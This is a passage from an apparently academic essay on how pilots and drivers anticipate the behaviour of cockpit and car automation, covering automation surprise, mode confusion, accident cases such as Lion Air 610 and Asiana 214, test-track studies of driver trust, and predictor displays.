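NASA researchers have recently studied anticipation itself, focusing on how pilots manage speed and height during descent. In *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation*, Billman, Corry and colleagues note that little research has examined how to describe, teach or measure anticipation in pilots of highly automated aircraft. They found that airline pilots scored much better on a test of the relevant ideas after an online tutorial, but the study had no control group. Billman and colleagues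 suspect that a proactive approach also helps pilots stay engaged and set priorities, but say this needs considerable further investigation. Sarter likewise finds that there are still limited data on how pilots divide their attention and how well their monitoring works.

In a simple direct test, crews with the same training and displays would fly the same route, and half of them would state before each phase what the automation should do next and when. Researchers could then introduce failures, such as the wrong vertical mode, and compare how soon each group noticed them. Some failures would have to be unforeseeable, to test whether predicting makes crews slower to notice those.

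### When an expectation hides the evidence

A serious objection to anticipatory supervision is that people often fail to see what they are not looking for. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people followed one part of the action in a video, and almost half of them failed to notice an unexpected event in the same place, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through.

Expectations can also make people see what isn't there. The crew of Spanair flight 5022 went through the appropriate checklist before takeoff but did not notice that the flaps were in the wrong position. The aircraft crashed shortly after leaving the runway. The pilots expected the flaps to be set, and a check was due at the right time, but it failed, perhaps because after hundreds of takeoffs with the flaps correctly set they saw what they expected to see.

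One reply is that reactive monitors have expectations too. A pilot who waits for something to go wrong assumes that things are normal, which is vaguer than a prediction and so harder to contradict. The airspeed display can contradict a prediction that the airspeed should stop falling at 140 knots, but almost any single reading is compatible with the assumption that everything is fine. On this view, the problem with the Spanair check was that the pilots treated it as a formality. The check protects pilots only if they read the actual flap position and are prepared to find it wrong.

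Anticipation helps only with the events an operator has predicted. A pilot concentrating on the start of the descent may well be slower to see a problem with the fuel. Operators therefore need alarms as well as predictions, and the NASA model includes both, since it allows for information that an alert or another person brings to the pilot's attention. But alarms can fail, and a person fixed on a wrong understanding can miss even a loud one. On the Spanair aircraft, a fault had disabled the warning that should have sounded when the crew tried to take off. In the crash of Tatarstan Airlines flight 363, the ground warning called out "terrain" while the pilot, probably disoriented, kept pushing the nose down.

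### The effort of predicting

Predicting takes mental work, and supervisors are often busiest when predictions would be most valuable. During a descent, a pilot may have to reprogram the route, talk to the controller and configure the aircraft within a few minutes. Trying to predict the automation's next action at every step could use up the attention that prediction is supposed to save.

Reactive monitoring also takes effort, because sustained watching is hard work. Pilots can also do much of the predicting in advance. During the cruise they have time to brief the descent, decide what should happen at each stage, and agree what they will do if it doesn't. Skilled crews move as many other tasks as they can out of the periods when the flight path will need attention. Predicting also takes less effort with practice. *A Model of Monitoring as Sensemaking* describes a cycle of posing a question,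 gathering evidence and assessing what it means for action, which may be fluent or effortful. A captain who has watched the same aircraft level off thousands of times probably predicts the next level-off without noticing the effort.

Preparation loses much of its value when the plan changes late. If a controller shortens the route during the approach, the crew's predictions about where to slow down and descend no longer apply, and the crew must make new ones just as their workload rises. It may then be better to predict less. A pilot can check only whether the aircraft can still descend and slow down in the distance left, or can use a simpler mode, as most of the experienced pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study did soon after takeoff.

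### Failures to see

One objection, based on accident and incident records, is that prediction addresses the wrong problem. In 1996, Jones and Endsley classified errors of situation awareness in aviation and attributed 76% of them to the first level, perception. Misunderstanding and faulty projection together accounted for the other 24%. On these figures, designers would do more good by making information easier to see than by encouraging pilots to think ahead.

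The classification records the level at which awareness failed, but not necessarily why. A pilot may fail to look at a label because nothing led the pilot to expect a change there, as Sarter and Woods suspect happened at Bangalore. The error counts as a failure of perception, even though an accurate prediction would have prevented it. Projection's share of errors will also be small, however much it matters, if analysts assign each error to the earliest level that failed, because they then count a projection failure only when the person perceived and understood everything correctly.

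In the 747-400 study, the team recorded where pilots looked, which allows a rough check on the objection. Of the 16 pilots who did not correct the mode, nine had looked at the label. A larger or brighter label would probably not have helped these nine much, because they either had not taken in which mode it named or had not known what that mode would do. It might have helped the other seven, and so might a habit of asking, before each descent, whether the current mode would start it.

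## Automation surprise: when the prediction is wrong

An automation surprise occurs when the automation acts, or fails to act, contrary to what the operator expected. Woods and Sarter trace it to an earlier moment, when what the crew think they have set the system up to do first differs from what it will do. The crew may not notice the difference for a long time if it does not affect what the aircraft does in the meantime.

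Pilots described one such gap in Sarter and Woods's survey of Boeing 737-300 crews. When the crew enter a lower speed on the cruise page of the flight management computer during the cruise, the computer does not copy the change to the descent page. If the old descent speed is higher than the new cruise speed, the aircraft accelerates at the top of descent, when the pilots expect it to slow down. The crew make the mistake when they enter the new speed, but the first sign of it may come an hour later. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover a gap from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, which may leave too little time to recover.

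Mode confusion is a narrower idea. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, gives a common definition, in which the crew believe the system is in one mode when it is in another, and so respond inappropriately. This response is a mode error, such as giving a command that suits one mode while another is active. Mode confusion often leads to a surprise, but not always, because the crew may never find out that they had the wrong mode in mind. A surprise can also happen without mode confusion, since the pilots in the cruise-speed example could have known the active mode and still been wrong about the speed.

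Surprise differs from startle, which is a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A loud alarm can startle a pilot who expected it, and a slow drift off course can surprise a pilot without startling them. A broken component may cause a surprise, but surprises also happen when nothing is broken, as in the cruise-speed example.

### Where the wrong prediction comes from

Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, names two main causes: an inadequate mental model and inadequate information about the automation's current state.

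Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe studied airline pilots' mental models in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* by asking 202 pilots to explain five events in which a working autopilot did something unexpected. Of the 178 pilots whose questionnaires were usable, all explained the takeoff event and half explained each of the other four.

| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
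|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam leading to the runway and turned back towards it | The turn onto the beam was too sharp for the autopilot's limits | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | The autopilot had already entered altitude capture and did not respond to the new target | 49% |
| Flew straight ahead after takeoff although the pilot had selected a turn | The autopilot holds its takeoff track until it reaches a certain height | 48% |
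| Flew straight on after the pilot entered a change of runway | The change left a gap in the programmed route | 29% |
| Missed altitude restrictions on a programmed descent | Its height, speed and distance ruled them out, by a calculation the pilot cannot see | 21% |

The pilots did best on the event that has an equivalent in manual flying, where a pilot who turns too late also overshoots the beam. They did worst on the two events that depend on how the flight management computer stores and uses data. Captains averaged nearly 11,000 flight hours and first officers about 2,400, but neither rank nor flight hours predicted who could explain the events.

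Some of these scores may be too low, because some events did not apply to the aircraft a pilot was flying and a blank answer counted as wrong. But the pilots' task was easier than prediction, since they already knew from the question what the aircraft had done. A pilot who cannot explain an event after learning that it happened is unlikely to have foreseen it.

Other surprises happen because the operator is wrong about the system's current state. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, studied reports that US airline crews sent to a confidential safety reporting system in 2012. They found 234 reports in which the automation had surprised the pilots, and could identify the trigger in 213. In 66% of those 213, the trigger was the pilots' own actions. Typically, a controller changed the route, a pilot made a mistake while entering the change, and the aircraft later turned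 somewhere unexpected. The pilot may have known how the computer follows a route but was wrong about which route it contained.

Pilots made most of these mistakes under outside pressure. They were trying to follow a controller's instruction in 52% of the cases they triggered, and dealing with an equipment problem in another 20%. The reports do not always show whether a pilot had the wrong mental model or the wrong information. Only some pilots later worked out what they had done.

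A third source of surprise is a function that the operator was never told about, such as one on the Boeing 737 MAX. Studying the manual more carefully cannot fill this gap in the operator's mental model.

### How often it happens

Wiener asked Boeing 757 pilots whether the automation still did things that surprised them. Sarter and Woods report that about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft said it did, and about 20% said there were modes and features they did not understand.

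Sarter and Woods asked 737-300 pilots at one airline to rate the same statements and got similar ratings. They also asked the pilots to describe actual events. Pilots returned 135 of the 887 questionnaires (15%), and those with an event to describe may have been more likely to reply.

Vertical navigation logic accounted for 38 reports. In 25 of these, pilots could not picture the descent path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what it did to follow that path. Another nine described descents that failed to start, and four described abrupt control actions. Uncommanded mode changes accounted for 28 reports. Another 54 reports described the computer rejecting pilots' entries, mostly because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, so an entry that worked on one aircraft could fail on another.

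De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each experienced about three automation surprises a year. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes, and during duty periods of over eight hours. Fewer than 10% led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong altitude or speed.

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, analysed the same questionnaires and reported that the median pilot flew 28 flights a month. At that rate, three surprises a year would be roughly one in every 110 flights. Of the 180 surprises that pilots described, only one caused any damage. One pilot described an aircraft that turned back towards the start of an approach after the crew had reprogrammed it. The pilot knew why this happened, and the surprise lasted a fraction of a second.

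More recent surveys suggest that the problem persists. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade, 2022) found an average of two mode confusions a year among 145 pilots, with vertical navigation the most confusing. This is lower than the Dutch figure, but mode confusion is a narrower category. Scheck (2023) presented a survey by the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' body, in which 77% of 1,428 usable reports concerned inappropriate behaviour by automated systems. Most of those that named a system named the autoflight system. The questions were open and the answers varied widely, so Scheck advises against relying on the numbers.

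These surveys all depend on what pilots remember and choose to report. Their questions also differ, so they cannot show whether surprises have become more or less common since Wiener's study.

They also do not count surprises that pilots fail to notice. In the Dutch survey, 89% of pilots said they had discovered their latest surprise themselves, and none credited air traffic control. In Trippe and Mauro's reports, controllers noticed the problem before the pilots or at the same moment in 20% of cases, and in 69% of those in which the aircraft had left its course. The safety reports probably contain more of the deviations that controllers care about. Deviations from course are also hard to see from the cockpit. If a pilot has entered the wrong route, the map shows the aircraft exactly on the programmed line, while the controller can see that it is off the cleared route.

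### Asiana 214 and the 737 MAX

In July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, an online news summary, attributes the crash partly to the crew wrongly expecting the autothrottle to maintain a safe airspeed.

During the approach, the pilot flying selected a mode that made the aircraft start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a hold mode, which leaves the levers where the pilot puts them, much as the 737's autothrottle does above 64 knots on takeoff. The engines stayed at idle and the airspeed fell far below its target. The US National Transportation Safety Board included the unintended loss of automatic speed control in the probable cause. It also found that Boeing's documentation and the airline's training did not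 describe the system adequately.

The 737 MAX accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, explains that MCAS was meant to make the MAX feel and pitch like the previous generation of 737. Boeing's manuals did not describe MCAS to pilots, and the crew of Lion Air flight 610 did not know about it when they took off in October 2018.

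A sensor on the left side of their aircraft was sending false data about the angle at which the wing met the air. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's stick shaker began warning of a stall and kept shaking. Other alerts then indicated that the left and right instruments disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, they unknowingly armed MCAS, which acted on the false data and began pushing the nose down.

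Other systems, such as the autopilot, can also move the stabiliser when they fail, but pulling back on the control column then stops the electric motor. MCAS disables that safeguard because it is designed to push the nose down while the pilot is pulling back. Barshi and colleagues conclude that pilots could not predict the aircraft's behaviour, although its designers could predict it completely. They argue that comparing a formal model of the machine with the pilot's model during design could have revealed the conflict.

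The captain kept the aircraft flying through 21 activations by using a thumb switch to raise the nose after each one. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not use the switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The captain had not mentioned the repeated corrections, and Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not have been fully conscious of them. If so, he had learned to time the corrections without forming a belief that he could pass on to the first officer.

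The Asiana crew had a chance to predict what the autothrottle would do, although their training had prepared them poorly, and they could see the airspeed falling. The Lion Air crew could not have foreseen the first activation of MCAS. But knowing about MCAS did not guarantee a recovery. Pilots had supposedly learned about it and how to disable it by March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in the second MAX accident.

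### Searching for a new explanation

Rankin, Woltjer and Field describe what follows a surprise as sensemaking, in which people try to fit what they observe into an explanation. In de Boer and Dekker's summary of this account, a crew begin with a frame, their current understanding of the situation. The frame guides what they look at and how they interpret it, so they may disregard signs that don't fit. They are surprised when they realise the mismatch is too large to ignore, and then look for a frame that fits better.

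When operators adopt a new frame, they make new predictions from it. Suppose a 737 stays level at the top of descent. If the pilots suspect that they forgot to lower the altitude on the mode control panel, they can select a lower one and expect the aircraft to start down. If it stays level, they need another explanation. Working out what went wrong therefore depends on the same skill as anticipation, but operators have less time to do it.

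The Lion Air crew had to search under very bad conditions. The captain called for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which was sensible given the alerts and could have shown that the aircraft was not about to stall. The first officer had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that they completed it. Barshi and colleagues think that fear and the constant shaking probably reduced the pilots' ability to reason through a complicated problem. Woods and Sarter call this general pattern the escalation principle. As a problem gets worse, a crew has more to monitor, work out and tell each other, so a system that is hard to understand demands the most attention when they are busiest.

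Pilots can often recover from a surprise before they know what caused it. In the 200 cases where Trippe and Mauro could compare the level of automation before and after the surprise, pilots took manual control in 45% and used some form of automation to recover in the rest. They took manual control in 42% of the surprises in vertical navigation but only 22% of those in lateral navigation, perhaps because a wrong turn on a map is easier to understand and correct than a wrong descent.

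Taking manual control stops the unwanted behaviour, which may be all that matters at the time. But it doesn't help the pilot understand why the automation behaved that way, so the same surprise can happen again unless somebody investigates afterwards.

### Does "loss of mode awareness" explain an accident?

In 2004, the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticised the use of terms such as "loss of situation awareness" and "complacency" to explain accidents. Their argument applies equally to "loss of mode awareness". Suppose an investigator says a crew missed a mode change because they had lost mode awareness. If the only evidence for the loss is that they missed the change, the investigator has renamed the event without explaining it. No evidence could count against such an explanation, and it can be applied to accidents that have little else in common.

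In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied that situation awareness, workload and trust are well-supported scientific concepts, which researchers can measure separately from performance and use to predict it.

Their reply is convincing for experiments. In the simulator study, Sarter and Woods asked pilots to predict which mode labels would appear. The answers showed what the pilots expected, whether or not anything later went wrong. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is stronger for fatal accidents, because investigators can rarely ask the crew such questions afterward. A cockpit recording sometimes provides independent evidence, such as a pilot saying aloud what the aircraft is about to do. Without such evidence, an investigator who reports "loss of mode awareness" is saying little more than that the crew didn't respond to the mode.

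De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare two accounts of surprise. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, operators trust the automation too much, check it less and lose awareness of what it is doing. The other is Rankin, Woltjer and Field's sensemaking account, which is based on changing frames. De Boer and Dekker reasoned that if overtrust were the cause, a surprise should reduce trust, an alarm or a colleague should usually reveal it, and pilots should blame complacency. Instead, 59% of pilots reported no loss of trust, most had noticed the surprise themselves, and only 38 of the 180 who described a surprise (21%) named too much trust or complacency as a cause. De Boer and Dekker concluded that the data favoured the sensemaking account.

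The test provides only limited support for that conclusion. Complacent pilots may not recognise their own complacency, and pilots who never noticed a surprise could not report it. Pilots most often gave a system malfunction as the cause, in 63% of cases. De Boer and Dekker counted this as a lack of understanding because aircraft systems are so reliable, but they did not check whether anything had failed. Dekker had also long argued against the approach he was testing.

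Woods and Sarter attribute automation surprises to a breakdown in coordination between people and machines, rather than to the pilot or the automation alone. They found that designers often responded to surprises by saying that the system had "performed as designed" and that the human had behaved erratically. They say surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

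An analyst can check for each of these conditions before an accident happens, and the Lion Air flight met all three. "Loss of mode awareness" would be a poor description of that accident, because the pilots could not lose awareness of a function they had never heard of.

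## Foreseeing the limits of the automation

A driver who uses adaptive cruise control every day often sees it brake for slower cars, and can compare each braking with what they expected. Predicting when it will not brake is harder, because the driver learns little when the system does nothing. To the driver, a car that has failed to detect an obstacle looks the same as one that has detected it and is about to brake. The dashboard usually shows that the system is on and what speed it is holding, but seldom shows what it has failed to detect.

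Uneventful driving can also mislead drivers about the automation's limits. Suppose a car mishandles something once every 200 hours on average. About 78% of drivers would go 50 hours without a failure, just as they would in a perfect car. Those hours also wouldn't teach them about situations that never came up, such as a mattress in the lane.

Few drivers will meet enough dangerous situations to learn from them. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) cites a Swedish figure of one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 39.1 million kilometres of passenger car travel.

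### System limits and malfunctions

If a car was not built to detect an object lying in its lane, that is a system limit. A malfunction occurs when the system stops working as its designers intended, for example because a brake pump fails. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) contrasts limits, which manufacturers declare and often describe in the manual, with "silent failures", malfunctions that come without a warning.

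Drivers can often foresee a limit by watching the road ahead. The car may be unable to sense faded markings, roadworks, a pedestrian or a sharp bend, or to steer or brake hard enough for them. A failing brake pump usually gives no such sign, so the driver can only stay ready to take over.

Some cases fall between a limit and a fault. Snow can block a sensor, and a driver who sees the snow can expect trouble even though it will appear as a fault. Some limits are also hard to foresee. Victor and colleagues point out that a car may react to some threats and not others, depending on its sensors and the surroundings. A driver who has read that the car may miss objects on the road still can't tell whether it will miss a particular one.

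A driver can anticipate a limit without knowing whether the car will handle a particular obstacle, by assuming that it won't whenever conditions are doubtful. Braking for an obstacle that the car would have handled delays the driver by a few seconds, while failing to brake for one that the car has not detected may cause a crash.

### Thirty minutes behind another car

Victor and colleagues tested whether drivers would do this. Their 106 participants, all Volvo employees whose work did not involve developing driving automation, took part in one of three experiments on a test track near Gothenburg. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. There was no other traffic, and two staff members rode along, one as a backup safety driver. The automation drove almost perfectly for about 30 minutes.

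The cars then approached an obstacle in the lane, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable dummy car. Drivers could see it briefly from a bend when they were 11 to 14 seconds away, before the lead car hid it again. The lead car swerved around the obstacle when the drivers were about three seconds away from it.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car was designed to drive the whole route itself but that they should supervise it. The drivers got no reminders to pay attention. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Nobody crashed, because the car braked for the obstacle by itself, but only one driver began to steer before the car braked.

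The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves, because the car neither braked nor warned them. In the second experiment, 16 drivers first read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their responsibility for safety. In the third, 60 drivers had half an hour of training, most of them in a classroom between a day and two weeks before the drive. They were told that the car did not detect objects on the road, and they watched a video in which a driver had to brake or steer around one. All 76 drivers got reminders if they looked away too much, and half of those in the third experiment also got reminders to hold the steering wheel.

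| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training session | Eyes on the road | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training session | Eyes on the road | Dummy car | 3 of 15 |
| Training session | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training session | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Dummy car | 5 of 15 |

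In all, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. The reminders did affect where drivers looked. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who received them were looking ahead 93% of the time, against 76% in the first experiment. Over the whole drive, the share was only slightly higher in the second experiment (82% against 79%), but nobody in the second looked away for more than eight seconds at a time. Nine of the drivers who were required to hold the wheel crashed, and seven of them were holding it as they approached the obstacle.

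The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but with about 15 drivers in each group, the experiments could have detected only large differences. Every driver who had to avoid the obstacle had received some instructions and some reminders, so the experiments also cannot show how many would have crashed without them. They do show that telling drivers about a limit and making them look at the road are not enough to make all of them act when they encounter it.

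Halfway through the drive in the second experiment, each of the 16 drivers' cars drifted into the next lane, and six drivers did not stop it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that experience of one kind of problem may not prepare drivers for another, or that the drivers had regained their trust in the automation by then.

### Why the drivers did not act

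Victor and colleagues explain the crashes as an "expectation mismatch", meaning that the drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. One driver had been about to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". Another trusted the car because it had driven without error and kept braking for the car in front. This driver judged how the car would handle an obstacle by how well it had followed another car.

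If this explanation is right, the drivers did anticipate the car's behaviour, but they wrongly expected it to act. Waiting was reasonable given that expectation, but it used up the time they needed to respond. At 70 km/h, the car in the first experiment began braking two seconds, or about 39 metres, from the obstacle, and it needed about 34 metres to stop at its maximum braking rate. A driver who waits until then to see whether the car brakes has almost no time left to stop it at that rate, and will have to steer around the obstacle.

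Pipkorn and colleagues went through the video of the same 76 drivers and noted when each one showed surprise, put their hands on the wheel, steered and braked. Signs of surprise included a change of expression or sitting up to see better. They then compared drivers who said afterwards that they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle with drivers who had not.

| Median time before reaching the obstacle (seconds) | 46 high-trust drivers | 26 low-trust drivers |
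|---|---|---|
| Showed surprise | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Put hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Began to steer | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Both groups apparently noticed something unusual at about the same time, but the drivers who trusted the car acted later, and all 21 drivers who crashed were in this high-trust group. Holding the wheel made no significant difference to when drivers began to steer.

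Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and responds to errors in those predictions. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle's image grows in the driver's view. A driver who expects the car to brake will tolerate faster growth before acting than one who expects to do the braking. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which adaptive cruise control failed without warning as the car ahead braked. Drivers using it braked later than those using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for the car ahead.

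Expectation probably doesn't fully explain the crashes. Seven of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment did not report noticing the obstacle before the lead car moved, although they had looked at it when it was visible earlier. People can look straight at something without taking it in, as in the experiment with the gorilla suit. Among the high-trust drivers, those who crashed also tended to show surprise later than those who did not, though the difference was not significant by Pipkorn and colleagues' strict standard. They also cite an analysis finding that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Looking at the obstacle in the last few seconds may not make up for that inattention.

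The setting may also have mattered, and more drivers might have steered on a real road. Some said that the test was controlled and that hitting the target probably would not have been dangerous. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. The obstacles were soft, staff were in the car, and the drivers worked for the company that made it.

What drivers say after a crash is also weak evidence of what they expected before it. A driver who has just hit a bag may report having trusted the car as a way to explain why they did nothing. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and late responses as an association, not as proof that trust caused the delay. Trust also poorly explains the behaviour of some drivers, since three of those who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised early on that they needed to intervene.

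Even so, of these accounts, only expectation explains why two groups of drivers showed surprise at about the same time but acted at different times. It also suggests that knowledge from training can go unused, as it did when pilots who knew about the autothrottle forgot to disconnect it. Some of the trained drivers left the car to handle an object on the road, although they had learned that it would not detect such objects. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust built up over half an hour of smooth driving may override what drivers learn beforehand.

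In Beggiato and Krems's more encouraging study, correctly informed drivers paid more attention to the road the first time they met a problem. The test-track result complicates this finding, because most drivers there were looking at the road as they approached the obstacle. Besides watching the road, a driver has to conclude that the car will not act.

### Automated and manual driving compared

None of the three test-track experiments included people driving manually, so they cannot show how many manual drivers would also have hit the obstacle with three seconds' notice. A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, did compare manual and automated driving, using hazards such as pedestrians approaching the road.

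Drivers first took relevant action significantly later, and closer to a collision, in Level 2 automation than in manual driving, where most responded proactively. But automation had no consistent effect on when they first looked at the hazards. The only significant difference was for a pedestrian who never stepped into the road. The researchers thought this difference might be due to chance, because drivers usually looked at the pedestrian before they could tell what he or she would do.

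This supports the view that automation can delay a response even when the driver looks in time. It does not show why, since a driver whose hands are off the wheel also needs time to take hold of it. Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers who already had their hands on the wheel steered no earlier, which suggests that this extra movement isn't the main cause. They acknowledge that holding the wheel may help with other problems, such as a sudden wrong turn by the car, which a driver might counter by reflex.

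### Training that does not match the car

An experiment for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration varied what drivers believed about a car separately from what it could do. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested 96 people in an Infiniti with its steering system set to high or low capability. Some drivers received training that matched the setting, while others received training that made the system sound more or less capable than it was.

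The participants drove on public roads to get used to the car, then moved to a test track. There they completed twelve trials, in which they texted, watched a video or only supervised the automation. In the seventh trial, the steering system malfunctioned for about half the drivers, and the car began to leave its lane. The others encountered a limit of the automation, when a vehicle ahead moved away and revealed a slow-moving one.

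On the public road, drivers whose training had described a highly capable system were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whether or not the car was highly capable. Their behaviour therefore depended more on the training than on what the car did. But neither the training nor the car's capability affected how quickly drivers responded to the surprise.

The experiment's design weakens that finding as evidence against the importance of expectations. There were eight combinations of training, capability and surprise, with an average of only 12 drivers in each. The training also concerned the steering, whereas the slow vehicle tested whether drivers expected the car to brake. Several drivers in that event left all the braking to the adaptive cruise control. They came from every training group, so they presumably based their prediction on something else, such as their experience of the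 cruise control on the way to the track.

After a surprise, drivers in all groups were more likely to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road in the remaining trials, and they spent less time looking at the video and their texts. This fits the view that drivers grasp a limit when they experience it. But the drivers on the Volvo test track had also experienced a problem, and five of them still hit the bag. Drivers may become more watchful after a surprise without learning what else the car cannot do.

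### What drivers believe their cars can do

Drivers outside experiments may not know which systems their cars have. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 US owners whose cars came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard, according to a catalogue of models. Of these owners, 17.1% wrongly believed that their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% that it had no lane keeping. Owners who were wrong often said they lacked information or had never used the system. Those who were correct and confident tended to mention having used it, clear feedback from the car or an explanation from the dealer.

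These owners underestimate their cars, which seems less dangerous than overestimating them. Every car in the survey had both systems, so no owner could wrongly claim to have one. The survey therefore cannot show how many people rely on a function that their car lacks.

Others know they have the systems but disagree about what happens when they intervene. This matters when the automation reaches a limit, because a driver who takes over may have to predict immediately which tasks the car will keep doing. In an online survey for *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) asked 838 people who would control the car's speed, distance and steering after the driver pressed a pedal or turned the wheel. For a car with Level 2 automation, 87.4% thought the driver would control the speed after pressing the brake, and 76.9% thought the driver would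 also have to steer. Opinions were more divided about who controls the speed after the driver turns the wheel, and who steers after the driver presses the accelerator.

Kim and colleagues compared the owner's manuals of nine brands and found that which function braking switches off also depends on the make and model. Suppose a driver sees roadworks ahead and brakes. In one car, the steering assistance stays on and may follow the wrong markings, while in another it switches off and the car may drift unless the driver steers. A driver who has changed cars could correctly foresee that the assistance might follow the wrong markings, but still cause the car to drift by braking without steering.

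About half of the respondents had used adaptive cruise control and a third had used lane keeping, so many of them were guessing. Their answers are useful to designers because they show what people naturally expect, but they don't measure how often experienced owners are wrong about their own cars.

Better information may not correct such beliefs. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) observed 16 people on a public highway in a car that offered Level 2 automation and a simulated Level 3, in which a hidden human drove. They told participants beforehand what each level could and could not do. Level 3, for example, was available only on certain roads at up to 80 km/h, in free-flowing traffic and with clear lane markings.

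Each person used two versions of the display, one designed to make the driver's responsibilities clearer. With both versions, people confused the modes, took wrong actions and left out necessary ones. Novakazi and colleagues traced many of these errors to people's existing ideas about what an automated car does. The study can identify this source of error, but it had too few participants to show how common it is.

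### Trust and the prediction of a particular failure

Researchers often say that drivers who leave too much to the car trust it too much. The standard remedy is calibrated trust, or trust that matches what the automation can do. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes several ways people come to trust a system, including analysis, analogy and feeling. The drivers on the Volvo test track described all three. Some reasoned from the car's record, one compared the obstacle with the car in front, and others had felt safe.

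A driver can have calibrated trust in a car and still not know when it will fail. Suppose a car handles all of 990 ordinary situations but only 5 of 10 that involve roadworks, for an overall success rate of 99.5%. A driver who trusts it to exactly that degree has calibrated overall trust, but will be far too relaxed at roadworks and a little too wary everywhere else. To supervise the car well, the driver needs to know that the failures happen at roadworks.

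An automated system's reliability can depend on context. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) studied how this affects the way people notice failures and where they look. In principle, telling operators about the context gives them a reason to look at a particular time, which an overall reliability figure cannot do.

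Trust can be more specific than this. A driver may trust the cruise control but not the lane centring, or trust both except in heavy rain. As trust becomes narrower, it comes closer to a prediction, until the two differ mostly in wording. On the Volvo test track, the researchers asked drivers how far they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle, not how far they trusted it in general. The finding that only high-trust drivers crashed is therefore largely about what they expected in that situation. It doesn't show that people with a high opinion of automation are bad at supervising it, and 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle.

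In Russell and colleagues' study, drivers' trust in the car was high, rose over the session and did not change significantly after the car failed unexpectedly, even though the drivers then put their hands back on the wheel and looked at the road more. They seem to have still thought well of the system but taken more care in case it failed again.

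## Displays, announcements and training that help operators predict

The drivers on the Volvo test track could see the obstacle in their lane, but nothing showed them whether the car had detected it. A display can supply this kind of information by showing where the system will be in a few seconds, what it will do next, or how close it is to a situation it can't handle. A voice can also announce an action beforehand. Training teaches operators to make better predictions without changing the machine.

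Researchers often judge these methods by whether people trust or like the system more afterwards, which is weak evidence that people predict it better. In Gajos and colleagues' toolbar experiment, for example, the predictable toolbar made people feel more in control but did not make them faster.

### Predictor displays

A predictor display uses a system's present state and a model of how the system moves to calculate and show its state a little later. Airliners have simple ones. An arrow beside the airspeed shows what the speed will be in ten seconds if it keeps changing at the present rate. An arc on the map shows where the aircraft will reach the selected altitude if it keeps climbing or descending as it is now.

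The simplest model assumes a constant speed. If an object is at position *x* and moving at speed *v*, its predicted position after *h* seconds is

*x* + *vh*.

The time *h* is the prediction's horizon. An error *e* in the measured speed puts the prediction off by *eh*. This model ignores acceleration, so if the object is speeding up or slowing down at a rate *a*, the prediction has an additional error of ½*ah*².

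Suppose an automated car is following a lorry travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The car's radar overestimates the lorry's speed by 0.5 metres per second, and the lorry begins to brake at 2 metres per second squared.

| Horizon (seconds) | Error from the speed reading (metres) | Error from ignoring the braking (metres) | Total error (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
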